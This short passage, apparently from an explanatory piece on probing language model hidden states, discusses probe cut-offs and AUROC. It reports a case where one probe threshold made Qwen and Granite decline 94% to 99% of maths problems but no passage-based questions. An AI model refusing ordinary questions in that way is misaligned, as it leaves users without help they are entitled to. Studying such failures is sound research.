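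The probe also needs a cut-off that works outside its training data. When Kamiński and colleagues used probes to decide whether Qwen and Granite should answer single questions, the same cut-off made the models decline 94% to 99% of the maths problems but none of the questions in a set that came with passages. The probes usually still ranked the questions within each set better than chance. AUROC measures only this ranking, so a good score did not reveal the problem with the cut-off.

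A probe has the best chance of adding information when it predicts what the model will do. A given model's hidden states depend entirely on the text it has processed. A careful reader can tell from that text whether the tenant has said who is on the lease, but it is harder to tell whether the model will use that fact in its next letter.
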